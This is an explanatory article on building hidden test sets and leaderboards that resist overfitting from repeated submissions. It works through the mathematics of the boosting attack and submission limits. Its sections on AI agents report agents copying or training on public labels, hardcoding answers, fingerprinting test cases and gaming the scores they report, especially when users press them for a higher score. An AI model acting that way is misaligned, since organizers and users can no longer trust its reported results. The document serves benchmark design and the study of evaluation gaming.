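# Designing hidden test sets that resist overfitting by repeated submission

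## Why repeated submission makes a hidden test set unreliable

A hidden test set is a set of cases that the organizer of a contest or benchmark uses to score entries, keeping either the cases or just their correct answers, called labels, secret from entrants. The organizer wants to estimate how well an entry would do on new cases of the same kind, and a hidden sample of such cases gives a good estimate if each entrant submits once. The estimate gets worse with repeated submissions because entrants can learn something about the hidden sample from every score.

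An entrant can be a person, a team or an AI system. Any solution an entrant produces is a candidate, and it becomes a submission when the organizer scores it on the hidden set. Feedback is everything the organizer sends back about a submission, including its score, rank, error messages and running times. Most contests post scores on a leaderboard, a ranking that changes as submissions arrive. Many organizers also divide the hidden set into a public set, whose scores appear during the contest, and a private set, whose scores appear only after submissions close. Even for the public set, the cases or labels stay secret.

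*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes the usual arrangement on Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction contests. Entrants get a training set that labels each case with its right answer, and a test set without labels. A submission is a list of guesses, one for each test case. Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest had 12,000 test cases, with 3,600 used for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the private one. Two hundred teams sent 1,830 submissions.

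In an optimization contest, the organizer scores valid solutions with a published formula, called an objective function, instead of an answer key, and entrants try to maximize or minimize the score. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) describes the AtCoder Heuristic Contest, a Japanese series that draws about a thousand participants each time. One problem asked for a short route that served a prescribed number of pickup and delivery points from a large collection on a grid. AtCoder runs each submitted program on 50 to 300 hidden cases and returns the score immediately. For contests of one to two weeks, it then computes the final ranking on a larger, separate hidden set, but for four-hour contests the leaderboard on the small set is the final ranking.

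### The overfitting gap

Write $S$ for the $n$ hidden cases, $acc_S(f)$ for the share of them that entry $f$ gets right, and $acc(f)$ for the share it would get right across the whole population that $S$ came from. The overfitting gap is

$$acc_S(f) - acc(f).$$

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, call this gap the bias. In an optimization contest, the average objective value replaces accuracy, and the sign is chosen so that a positive gap always means the hidden-set score is too good.

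For one entry, built without any feedback, the gap is zero on average. Chance still moves it up or down, with a standard deviation of at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, which is 0.8 percentage points for 4,000 cases. An organizer can tolerate that much random error, but three things push the gap upward: luck in picking the best of many entries, adaptive use of feedback (choosing a submission in the light of earlier scores), and code that recognizes the test cases. None of them requires a leak. Allouah and Duchi (2026) note in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that the dependence between model and test set arises even when the set stays hidden and no test example is in the training data.

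### Luck in picking the best of k

Suppose 4,000 entrants each submit one list of coin flips to a contest with 4,000 yes-or-no labels, without using any feedback. Every list has a true accuracy of 50%, but the scores vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The best of 4,000 such scores is typically about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the leader scores close to 53% by chance.

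In general the largest of $k$ normal draws lies roughly $\sqrt{2\ln k}$ standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying by $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ gives a gap of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{2n}}.$$

This error grows slowly with the number of entries because it depends on their logarithm. Going from 100 entries to 10,000 raises it by a factor of only 1.4. The number of hidden cases matters far more. If scores are equally noisy from case to case, the error in a contest with 50 cases, the low end of AtCoder's range, is about nine times that in a contest with 4,000. Blum and Hardt prove that no scoring rule can get the worst-case error below the order of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of entries and $n$ is the number of hidden cases, even when the entrants fix all their entries before the contest starts, so an organizer can reduce this error only by adding cases.

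Rankings in real contests are often somewhat more reliable than the formula predicts, because competing entries tend to fail on the same cases. Blum and Hardt saw this among the top 50 submissions to the photo contest. When they split the private data at random, the scores mostly rose or fell together, and a change shared by all entries does not affect which one is first.

### Why the usual confidence bound fails

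The standard guarantee for a test set starts from Hoeffding's inequality, a result about averages of independent, bounded quantities. For one fixed entry, with scores between 0 and 1, the chance that the hidden-set score misses the true score by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2\exp(-2\varepsilon^2 n)$. For $k$ fixed entries the chance of at least one such miss is no larger than the sum of the $k$ separate chances. Adding them up in this way is the union bound:

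$$\Pr\{\text{some entry misses by more than } \varepsilon\} \le 2k\exp(-2\varepsilon^2 n).$$

With 4,000 test cases and a 5% chance that the margin of error fails to hold, the margin is 2.1 points for a single entry and 3.9 points for 4,000 entries at once. These figures alone would give an organizer little reason to limit submissions.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for a fixed entry, meaning one that would have been the same whichever cases the organizer had drawn. An entrant who reads a score and then changes the model breaks that condition, because different cases would have produced a different score and so a different next model. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes this as a dependency between the model and the holdout data, with the symptom that the public score keeps improving while the true performance does not.

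The union bound can survive, but it has to cover more. The sum must run over every entry that the entrant might have sent under any possible history of feedback. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that counting descriptions in this way gives valid guarantees, and Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, state the result in a convenient form. If the final entry must be one of $M$ possibilities, and the list of possibilities does not depend on the hidden cases, then with probability $1-\delta$ its score is within

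$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the truth. For $k$ fixed entries $M = k$, which gives back the 3.9 points. Now let the feedback steer the entrant, and suppose that each score matters only through one bit, better or worse than some threshold. There are $2^k$ possible histories, so $\ln M$ can be as large as $k\ln 2$, and the margin grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$ instead of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. For $k = n = 4{,}000$ it comes to 59 points, which is no guarantee at all.

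One remedy is a scoring rule that allows fewer possible histories, which makes $M$ smaller. The Ladder does this by reporting a new score only when it clearly beats the entrant's previous best.

### The boosting attack

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that reaches the $\sqrt{k/n}$ rate, which the weak guarantee alone does not prove possible. The entrant needs no knowledge of the subject to carry it out. The hidden set is a list of $n$ labels, each 0 or 1, and the entrant proceeds as follows.

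1. Generate $k$ lists of random labels, one coin flip for each case.
2. Submit all of them and note the scores.
3. Keep the lists that scored at least 50% and throw the others away.
4. For each case, take the label that the majority of the kept lists give, and submit the result.

The name comes from boosting, which combines many weak predictors into a strong one. A random list matches about half of the hidden labels. The entrant keeps only the lists that match more than half, so each kept list is a very weak predictor of those labels. A vote among thousands of these lists combines their slight advantages over chance.

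Blum and Hardt's theorem gives the growth rate of the gain but not the constant, which a normal approximation supplies. The example here uses $n = 4{,}000$ labels and $k = 4{,}000$ random lists.

- A random list gets 2,000 labels right on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{4{,}000}/2 \approx 31.6$.
- The lists on the lucky side of the average exceed it by $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.798$ standard deviations, or about 25 labels. A kept list therefore agrees with any given hidden label with probability $0.5 + 0.399/\sqrt{n} \approx 0.5063$.
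- About half the lists survive, so roughly 2,000 votes fall on each label. The expected number of correct votes is $2{,}000 \times 0.5063 \approx 1{,}012.6$, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2{,}000}/2 \approx 22.4$.
- A majority needs 1,000 votes. The expected count is 12.6 votes above that, or 0.564 standard deviations, and a normal variable clears a bar that far below its mean with probability 0.714.

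The same steps with letters in place of numbers give an apparent accuracy of

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{k}{\pi n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The final entry therefore scores about 71% on the hidden set. On fresh cases it scores 50%, since it consists of coin flips that nobody has compared with those labels. The gap is 21 points, against the 3 points that the best of 4,000 coin-flip lists would show by luck. It also lies far outside the 3.9-point margin of the ordinary union bound. The 4,000 random lists all respect that margin, because the entrant wrote them without any feedback. Only the last submission, the vote, depends on the scores.

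Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The entrant did not need to know which 4,000. The final entry's public score improved steadily with the number of submissions, while its score on the other 8,000 labels stayed near chance.

This takes little adaptivity, which is uncomfortable for a contest designer. The entrant can write all 4,000 lists in advance, send them in one batch, and adapt only once, at the end. An entrant can also do better than a plain majority vote. Feldman and colleagues weight each list by its score, using the bad lists as well as the good ones, and gain more from the same number of submissions.

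A serious entrant would start from a decent model instead of coin flips. The entrant gains nothing on cases the model already gets right with confidence, but can leave those answers alone and randomize only the doubtful ones. As Feldman and colleagues suggest, the relevant $n$ is then the number of hard cases. Suppose even a good model can only guess between two labels on 1,000 of the 4,000 cases. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $k = 4{,}000$, the formula gives 87% accuracy on those cases instead of 50%, which adds about 9 points to the overall score. This is less than the 21 points gained from coin flips, but it is added to an already competitive score and would decide most contests.

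More possible labels make the attack harder, because a random guess is less likely to be right and each score reveals less about each label. Feldman and colleagues prove that with $m$ equally likely classes, an attacker needs at least on the order of $m$ times as many submissions for the same gain. They also tried their attacks on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 classes, starting from a standard model with about 75% accuracy. The most effective attack overfitted by about 3 percentage points with 5,000 submissions. It chose only between the model's top few guesses for each image, which removes much of the protection that many classes provide. A yes-or-no task with a few thousand cases is therefore especially vulnerable, and a large test set with many classes is considerably more resistant.

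Entrants can do this without committing fraud. Averaging one's best-scoring models is ordinary practice, and an entrant who uses public scores to choose which models to average is carrying out steps 2 to 4 with better inputs. Some of the gain will be real and some will be fitted noise, and the public score cannot separate the two.

### Code that recognizes the test cases

A submitted program can also score well on the hidden set and nowhere else by fingerprinting. It checks whether its input is one of the test cases and, if so, treats it differently, for example by looking up a stored answer or switching to settings that suit that case. The $\sqrt{k/n}$ rate for scores does not limit fingerprinting. Recognizing a case can change its result from poor to the best possible.

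Secret cases are harder to recognize than published ones, but a program reads its input when the organizer runs it, and it can leak information about that input through any feedback that depends on it. For example, if a program runs slowly whenever the first number in a case is even, its running time reveals whether that number is even. By repeating this over enough submissions, the entrant can build up a description of the case. The definition of feedback above is broad because an organizer who counts only scores would miss this kind of leak.

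A 2026 contest run by AIcrowd, a contest platform, and the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, offers a probable example. Entrants wrote programs that take the weights of a neural network and estimate the network's average outputs within a fixed computing budget. In the first phase, the organizers scored each submission on 50 public networks and 50 private ones. In the AIcrowd forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a participant asked about a submission that used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones, which the participant thought was very unlikely to be chance. Special handling of the public networks would produce this pattern, though the pattern does not prove intent. The organizers replied that prizes would depend on a new run, with entirely different networks from the same distribution.

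### What an AI agent changes

An AI agent here is a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the result and tries again. The most obvious change agents bring is an increase in the number of attempts. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, entered its ALE-Agent in a four-hour AtCoder contest in December 2025 and finished first in a field of more than 800. The agent generated many programs in parallel, making 4,773 calls to two language models, about 20 a minute, at a total cost of about $1,300. In March 2026 a Kaggle contestant used three language models to write over 600,000 lines of code and run 850 experiments. NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* reports that the winning entry combined 150 of the 850 resulting models.

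Those are counts of model calls and candidates, and a candidate makes the hidden set less reliable only if someone submits it. AtCoder gives its entrants a generator for practice cases, so ALE-Agent could do much of its testing without submitting. The Kaggle contestant rated models by cross-validation, repeatedly holding back part of the training data as a test. A large search can therefore involve a small $k$, but only if something limits $k$. The neural-network contest allowed each team 50 submissions per day, according to AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open*. Over the 94 days of its two main phases, that comes to 4,700 submissions per team, more than the worked example above needs. An agent can use all of them, though few human teams would.

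An agent can also respond to a score with a new version in minutes. A person needs hours or days, and that delay used to limit submissions even without a rule. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest in training small language models that drew more than 2,000 submissions in eight weeks, with hundreds a day at the busiest times. The vast majority of submitters mentioned using agents. OpenAI's staff could not inspect every entry by hand quickly enough to keep the leaderboard current, so they built an AI tool to sort entries and flag some for human review. Many submissions were small changes to the current leaders. When an entry that broke the rules got an unusually strong score, other agents sometimes copied the idea and built on it. In a contest with open entries like this one, the relevant $k$ is closer to the whole field's total than to any one team's, because entrants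 build on whatever scored well.

Agents also overfit during their own searches, before they submit anything. On MLE-bench, a benchmark made from past Kaggle contests, agents typically use the same validation set to guide the search and to choose the final entry. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which choosing the entry by true test score would have raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. It attributes this gap to reuse of the validation set and to agents gaming the scores they report to themselves.

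Finally, an agent can write programs that exploit any data they can access. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) gave coding agents 600 training examples and 200 public examples, with labels included, and withheld 200 private examples. After each of up to ten rounds, a simulated user reported the public score and asked for a higher one. Some agents wrote code that used the public labels as a shortcut, which raised the public score but not the private one. The public set was less protected than a true hidden set, because the agents could open the file containing its labels.

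Bertran and colleagues tested agents built on the Claude Opus model under two conditions. In the first, the agents had a neutral instruction ("Let the metric decide") and a scoring program kept the validation data out of their reach. They overfitted little. In the second, the agents had access to the validation data and were told to maximize the validation score no matter what. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never touched. The instruction and the access changed together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. A contest organizer controls only the access. Entrants choose the instruction, and when there is prize money they will probably tell their agents to maximize the score.

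## How much overfitting to plan for

A designer can plan for an entrant who deliberately attacks the hidden set, or for entrants who are only trying to build good solutions. The number of hidden cases the contest needs depends heavily on this choice. The table shows the overfitting gap, in percentage points, calculated with the formula for the boosting attack on yes-or-no labels that the entrant can only guess.

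| Hidden cases scored ($n$) | 100 submissions | 300 submissions | 5,000 submissions | 100,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15.5 | 25.5 | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| 5,000 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 21.4 | 49.4 |
| 50,000 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 7.1 | 28.8 |

Contests among people have mostly shown gaps of about a point or less. An organizer who could count on gaps that small would need few precautions. Some of the evidence on AI agents also looks reassuring, but it comes from searches in the left half of the table.

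### Contests among people

The broadest evidence comes from *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019), which covers 120 Kaggle classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle normally splits the test cases at random into public and private sets, so the public score minus the private score estimates the overfitting gap.

They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy, starting with a plot of private against public accuracy for every submission. In all but one contest, the two rose together. If entrants had mainly been fitting the public set, public accuracy would have risen in later submissions while private accuracy stayed flat.

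Overfitting should be worst among the top 10% of submissions by public score. In that group, two of the four contests with the most submissions showed little sign of a gap between public and private scores, and the other two showed gaps of about one percentage point in opposite directions. Public scores were higher in the Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge, which had 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public cases. Private scores were higher in the TensorFlow Speech Recognition Challenge, which had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public cases. A single attacker with 24,263 submissions and 3,171 yes-or-no cases could have reached an apparent accuracy of 94% by guessing.

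A more sensitive test did show signs of overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues randomly divided each submission's total mistakes between the two sets and calculated how often chance would produce a difference as large as the real one. In most of the four contests, large differences were more common than chance predicts. They were most common among the top submissions and least common among each team's first submission, which was made with the least feedback. Adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern, but many near-copies of one model can also distort the test. If the effect was real, it was small. The Allstate contest had about 200,000 test cases in all, so even a difference of half a point would stand out from chance.

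Five of the 34 contests had clearly larger average differences. In one, on detecting surfaces with a robot, the organizers confirmed that the public and private sets were not a simple random split. Another had about 4,000 test cases, but they were brain recordings from only seven people, so the set behaved more like a sample of seven than of 4,000. A third had 90 public cases, and the remaining two had private sets of 209 and 100 cases. Roelofs and colleagues do not count these as examples of adaptive overfitting. They suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum. Designers should still take the exceptions seriously, because small sets and related cases are common and make public scores unreliable even without adaptive overfitting. The other 86 contests, which used other scoring rules, looked broadly similar, but the Kaggle data did not allow error bars for them.

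A second line of evidence comes from Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019), who collected new test images for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, by following the original procedures. Bertran and colleagues report that accuracy fell noticeably on the new images, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over. If years of reuse had caused the fall, those improvements should have shrunk or disappeared. Slight differences between the old and new images are a more likely cause, though the two explanations are hard to separate with a newly collected set.

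A gap of one or two points may be harmless for research and still decide a prize. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares the public and private scores of its author's submissions to a Kaggle contest. The submission with the best private score, 0.860, had an unremarkable public score of 0.844. A reference model scored 0.856 in public but only 0.832 in private, so choosing between the two by public score would have discarded the better model. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes a contest where some of the top 100 public teams fell sharply, while teams that had avoided certain tweaks rose by 1,000 to 5,000 places. Such movements somewhat exaggerate the problem, because noise alone can reorder thousands of entries with nearly equal scores.

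The Kaggle results are weak evidence of how much one determined entrant with 5,000 submissions could overfit. Kaggle awarded prizes on the private score, so entrants had little to gain from deliberately fitting the public set. The large submission counts were also totals across all competitors, and the photo contest described earlier averaged only about nine submissions per team.

### Why the gaps stayed small

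Researchers have proposed several explanations, and a designer should ask whether each would still apply to an agent.

Horia Mania and colleagues (2019) point to the similarity of the models that people submit. Suppose two entries differ on a share $d$ of the cases. Only those cases can separate their scores, so the random error in the difference has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{d/n}$. With 4,000 cases, two unrelated lists of coin flips differ on about half of them, and the standard deviation is 1.1 points. For two models that differ on 5% of the cases, it is at most 0.35 points. Luck can therefore raise the best score among a thousand variations on one good model far less than the best score among a thousand unrelated guesses. Agents that use the same standard software will probably produce similar models too, but an agent that deliberately randomizes its doubtful answers will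 not.

Having many possible labels also makes overfitting harder, as described earlier. This protection comes from the task, so it does not depend on who the entrant is. It helps ImageNet, but it cannot explain everything, because forty of the contests in the Kaggle study were scored by AUC, which normally applies to yes-or-no tasks, and they showed the same general pattern.

A third explanation is that people respond to scores in limited ways. Tijana Zrnic and Moritz Hardt (2019) analyzed "natural analysts", whose reactions to past results follow patterns such as giving more weight to recent ones. Similarly, a researcher may change direction only after a clear gain. Suppose that an entrant makes 4,000 submissions against 4,000 cases but reacts to only 20 of the scores. The number of possible histories is then the number of ways to choose 20 positions out of 4,000, and its logarithm is about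 124. The earlier bound then gives a margin of error of 12.6 points, compared with 59 points for an entrant who reacts to every score. The smaller margin is still wide, and it depends on a habit that no rule enforces.

Many agents keep changes that bring only tiny gains. Autoresearch, a widely copied agent design, keeps any change that improves the validation score and discards the rest, so it will accept a gain of one case in 5,000.

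Bertran and colleagues favor a fourth explanation, that successful methods have short descriptions. A winning model can often be described by a familiar architecture, a training method and a few settings, and a description that short can hold little information about individual test cases. They found that fresh agents could usually match a result from a prompt of 32 tokens, or word fragments. The explanation applies only as long as entrants use ordinary methods, because a method that stores a guess for every hidden case has no short description.

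### Agents that see only a score

In the main experiment of Bertran and colleagues, which used the neutral instructions mentioned earlier, the agent was in nearly the same position as a contest entrant. It edited a training program, trained a model, submitted it and received one number. The validation set served as the public set, and a separate holdout set, about which the agent never received any information, served as the private set. The eight tasks included census data, image classification, language modeling and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The validation sets ranged from 5,000 to 50,000 cases, except the one for language modeling, which had 5 million tokens.

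The agents ran for up to several hundred iterations per task, and the experimenters measured the holdout score at each new best validation score. The two scores tracked each other closely on all eight tasks, and no overfitting appeared. New bests were rare. The experimenters followed 41, between four and eight per task, which suggests that most of the progress came in a few large steps. In separate runs where the agent learned only whether a model had beaten the previous best, the gaps between validation and holdout scores on the five classification tasks were between 0.0 and 1.9 points.

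Results are more mixed when the steps are smaller and the tasks less uniform. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents three times on each of 18 machine learning research tasks, with 100 experiments per run. All six agents used GPT-5.4 and saw only validation scores. At the end of each run, the software chose the program with the best validation score and tested it once. The researchers measured improvement over the starting program on a common scale, where 1 is usually the full range of the task's score.

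The average difference between validation and test improvement ranged from 0.025 for the best agent to 0.045 for the worst. Average test improvements were only 0.13 to 0.19, so the difference amounted to between 13% and 30% of the progress. Overfitting doesn't account for all of this. Zou and colleagues recorded the size of each difference without its sign, so the average also includes cases where test improvement exceeded validation improvement. Some tasks also test on deliberately different data. In one, the color of the training digits is correlated with the answer, and the test set reverses the correlation. On the other hand, the scale counts any result worse than the starting program's as zero improvement, which can hide part of a large drop.

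A rising score on held-out data does not rule out overfitting. *Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026) reports that agents improved on held-out data at every checkpoint of an evolutionary search, which repeatedly modifies the best programs found so far. The paper takes this as a sign that there was no overfitting. But an entry can improve from 60% to 65% on fresh cases while its public score rises from 61% to 72%, so that the public score overstates its performance by 7 points instead of 1.

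*VibeTraining-Bench* (October 2026) found that the leader on validation was often not the leader on the test. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.2% on the validation problems and 50.8% on the 2026 competition, where GLM-5.2 scored 63.3%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-6 Astra led on validation but scored 13.5% on the test, against 22.4% for Kimi K3. The validation and test problems may differ in difficulty, and AIME has only 30 problems a year, so these figures do not isolate the effect of overfitting. They do show that an organizer could easily pick the wrong winner from validation scores.

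The effect of longer searches is less clear. In *AIRA_2*'s runs, choosing an entry by validation score instead of true test score lost about 4 percentile points after 24 hours and slightly less after 72. *AIRA_2* attributes earlier reports of results worsening with time to noisy evaluation, but warns that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

### Small hidden sets

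Overfitting can be greater when a test set has a few hundred cases or fewer. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write programs to recognize Quran verses in noisy speech transcripts. The score was a sum of error rates, so lower was better. At first the agents could see all the recordings that determined the score, and a report printed the right answer after each mistake. All three Codex runs wrote between 19 and 41 verse numbers directly into their programs, while the Claude runs wrote in none.

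The researchers then let the agents work on 151 recordings and kept 107 back. They also removed the answers from the reports, told the agents about the held-out recordings and isolated the runs from one another. The stored verse numbers disappeared, but it is unclear which of the four changes was responsible. Large gaps remained between errors on the visible and held-out recordings. One Codex run had an error of 0.0075 on the visible recordings and 0.087 on the others. Another failed to reject a recording that contained no recitation, which added 0.5 to its score because the held-out set had only two such recordings.

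Codex tuned its programs much harder than Claude did, yet Codex's programs did somewhat better on the held-out recordings in the main part of the task, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121. Askarbekuly and colleagues conclude that the extra tuning was wasted effort but did no harm. Such tuning would still harm a contest organizer, because the visible score would greatly overstate how good the programs were.

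Optimization contests usually have small hidden sets because each case can take seconds to run. Two studies used ALE-Bench, a collection of AtCoder contest problems, and their results seem at first to conflict. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) ran four evolutionary systems for 100 iterations each on ten problems, then scored each program that had set a new best public score on AtCoder's private cases. Both the public and private scores improved in only 9 of 30 searches. For two of the four systems, the public score improved while the private score worsened on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on AtCoder's performance scale, while another system, ShinkaEvolve, lost 1,610 despite a higher public score.

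*Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared searches that had 5 public cases with searches that had 50, on 40 problems. Each search tested between about 27 and 96 programs and submitted the one with the best public result. For each of the six methods, the average hidden score differed by only 2 to 64 points between the two settings, on a scale where the methods scored roughly 1,400 to 1,560, and one method did better with 5 cases. If overfitting had been seriously harming the choice of program, hidden scores should have been much worse with 5 cases.

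The starting points probably explain much of the contrast. Xu and colleagues started every search from the problem statement, so most of the changes that raised the public score were large, real improvements. Pelleriti and colleagues started from long existing programs, which left fewer real improvements to find, so luck would account for more of the apparent ones. An average over 40 problems can also hide a few severe failures. The largest losses may come from programs that fail on a rare input rather than from overfitting in the usual sense. Under the official rules of most of these contests, a program that fails on any one hidden case scores zero, and a small public set can easily miss such an input.

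Some well-known hidden sets are this small. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites a statement by the organizers of ARC Prize, a contest of abstract visual puzzles, that by 2024 they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. If 10,000 unrelated entries each had a true accuracy of 50%, the best score would be about 19 percentage points too high by luck alone. Real entries resemble one another, so the actual error was probably smaller, but hardly negligible.

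### Agents that can open the answers

An agent with access to the labels can produce a much larger gap in very few attempts. The experiment described earlier, with 200 public examples, was a pilot for AgentPressureBench, the main subject of *Chasing the Public Score*. The benchmark extends the same set-up to 34 tasks from Kaggle contests, with up to 30 rounds in which the simulated user demands a higher public score. The researchers ran 13 language models three times on each task, for a total of 1,326 runs. Another model checked the agents' code for uses of the public labels that would not help on the private set.

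It flagged 403 runs (30%) according to the results section, but 462 according to the conclusion. The flagged runs covered all 34 tasks and 12 of the 13 models. In roughly half of the rounds where the agent exploited the labels, it copied them into its answers, and in nearly half it trained on them. On a task of reading old Japanese characters, Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect public score this way and a private score of zero.

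Stronger models exploited the public labels more often. After five rounds, the rank correlation between private performance and the rate of exploitation was 0.77. Organizers therefore can't expect more capable agents to exploit less, at least when a user is pressing them for a higher score. In a smaller experiment with four models and three tasks, changing the user's tone from polite to demanding made the first exploit occur earlier, at round 4 instead of about round 20. Explicitly banning the use of public labels for training, tuning or prediction reduced the share of runs with an exploit from 100% to 8.3% (one run in 12). An organizer could put such a ban in the contest files, but an entrant could delete it.

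These results show what an agent is likely to do with any part of the hidden set it can reach. They do not measure overfitting through scores, because the agents could read the labels and had no need to infer them. Keeping the labels out of reach is not always enough. In the experiments of *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), programs for graphics chips could score well by treating the tested configurations as special cases.

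### Choosing a planning assumption

The small gaps that Bertran and colleagues found are good evidence about contests that resemble their experiment, in which they ran a few hundred queries, gave neutral instructions and used at least 5,000 validation cases. The gaps are weaker evidence about contests that differ in any of these conditions.

The number of queries limits overfitting most. With 300 queries, a deliberate attack through the scores gains only 5.5 points on 5,000 yes-or-no cases and 1.7 points on 50,000. Severe overfitting by this route was hardly possible on the study's largest datasets. An entrant with 5,000 submissions can overfit much more, and will also spend more of the contest in the late phase, when real improvements are scarce and a higher score is more often luck.

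The neutral instructions leave another gap in the evidence, because neither Bertran and colleagues nor AgentPressureBench put an agent under strong pressure while showing it only scores, which is the usual situation in a contest with prize money. In the aggressive runs of Bertran and colleagues, and in AgentPressureBench, the agents could open the labels. An agent told to win at any cost could work out the boosting attack or read about it, since the method needs only a few lines of code.

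A small validation set can inflate the top score even when every entrant behaves well. With 500 hidden cases, the best of 300 unrelated entries near 50% accuracy will score about 6 points above its true accuracy by luck. A designer with a set that small should expect errors of several points, or somewhat less if the entries are similar.

A designer doesn't have to guess how entrants will behave if the hidden set is large enough for the number of submissions allowed. For small gaps, the formula behind the table simplifies to about $0.225\sqrt{k/n}$, so keeping the gap below one percentage point takes roughly 500 hidden cases per submission allowed to each entrant. Twenty submissions need 10,000 cases, which is also the minimum that Roelofs and colleagues suggest. These sizes assume a single entrant using a simple majority vote. A better-weighted vote or a group of cooperating entrants would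 require more hidden cases.

If the set is smaller than that, the choice depends on the stakes. For a research benchmark with at least 10,000 independent cases, a few hundred submissions per entrant and no prize, an organizer can reasonably plan for a gap of about one point. For a contest with prize money that allows agents, it is safer to assume the worst case, because one entrant can spoil the ranking and an organizer can rarely replace the hidden data halfway through. At 4,700 submissions per team, the number the neural-network contest allowed, the rule requires more than 2 million cases. Most organizers can't collect that many, so they have to reduce the number of submissions or the information in each score.

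## Limiting and delaying submissions

Most contests cap how often each team can submit, and Blum and Hardt describe this as Kaggle's main defense against overfitting to the public score. An organizer can calculate the cap from the number of hidden cases, or choose a cap and calculate how many hidden cases it requires.

### Calculating a limit

The simplest calculation assumes that entrants fix all their entries before they see any score. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error the organizer will accept, and $\delta$ the accepted chance that at least one score is off by more than that. Setting the union bound equal to $\delta$ and solving for the number of hidden cases gives

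$$n = \frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $k$ is the total number of submissions from all entrants, because the bound has to cover every score on the leaderboard. The second column of the table shows the result for an error of 1 percentage point and 95% confidence. The third column shows what an organizer needs against a single entrant who makes all $k$ submissions and uses the scores.

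| Submissions ($k$) | Cases needed for entries fixed in advance | Cases needed to hold the boosting attack to 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41,500 | 101,000 |
| 10,000 | 64,500 | 10.1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 87,500 | 1.01 billion |

With fixed entries, allowing ten times as many submissions requires only about 11,500 more cases. Accepting an error of 2 points instead of 1 divides all the figures in that column by four.

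The third column assumes a more efficient boosting attack than the one described earlier. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, keeps every random list, but inverts the ones that score below 50%, so each submission contributes a vote. In Zheng's simulation with 1,000 hidden labels, the score rose from 50% to about 80% within 1,000 submissions. The normal approximation used before gives an accuracy of $\Phi(\sqrt{2k/(\pi n)})$ for this version, or 79% in Zheng's case. Small gaps are close to $\sqrt{k/n}/\pi$, so the organizer needs

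$$n \approx \frac{k}{\pi^2\varepsilon^2},$$

which is about 1,000 cases per submission for a gap of 1 point. That is twice the requirement for an attacker who throws away half the lists.

Most organizers have a fixed amount of data and have to choose $k$. Since $\pi^2$ is close to 10, the rule becomes $k \approx 10\varepsilon^2 n$. An organizer with 10,000 yes-or-no labels can allow each entrant about 10 submissions if a gap of 1 point is acceptable, 40 for 2 points and 250 for 5 points. These figures assume that the entrant has to guess every label. If good models can already predict three quarters of the labels, the attack adds half as much to the overall score, so the organizer can allow four times as many submissions.

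This rule protects against one known attack but is not guaranteed to protect against others. The earlier bound, which assumes that each score conveys only one bit of useful information, requires about 3,500 test cases per submission for a margin of 1 point. Real scores usually convey more than one bit.

The calculation gives a total for the whole contest, but many organizers announce only a daily cap. Ten submissions a day come to 300 in a month and 900 in three months, so extending the deadline also gives entrants more chances to overfit the hidden set. It is better to set the total first and then choose a daily cap that spreads the submissions over the contest.

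### What a limit leaves free

A submission limit does not restrict how many candidates an entrant can produce without submitting them. Entrants in the Kaggle contest won with AI agents in March 2026 had to predict which customers would leave a telephone company. According to NVIDIA, the winner directed GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 through the 850 experiments mentioned earlier and scored them by cross-validation. The agents saved the predictions of both good and bad models for the training and test customers.

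The agents then searched for useful combinations, sometimes adding one model at a time and sometimes training new models on the predictions of old ones. The winning entry had four layers of such models. None of these steps requires a score from Kaggle, so in principle one submission would have been enough. NVIDIA does not report how many submissions the contestant made.

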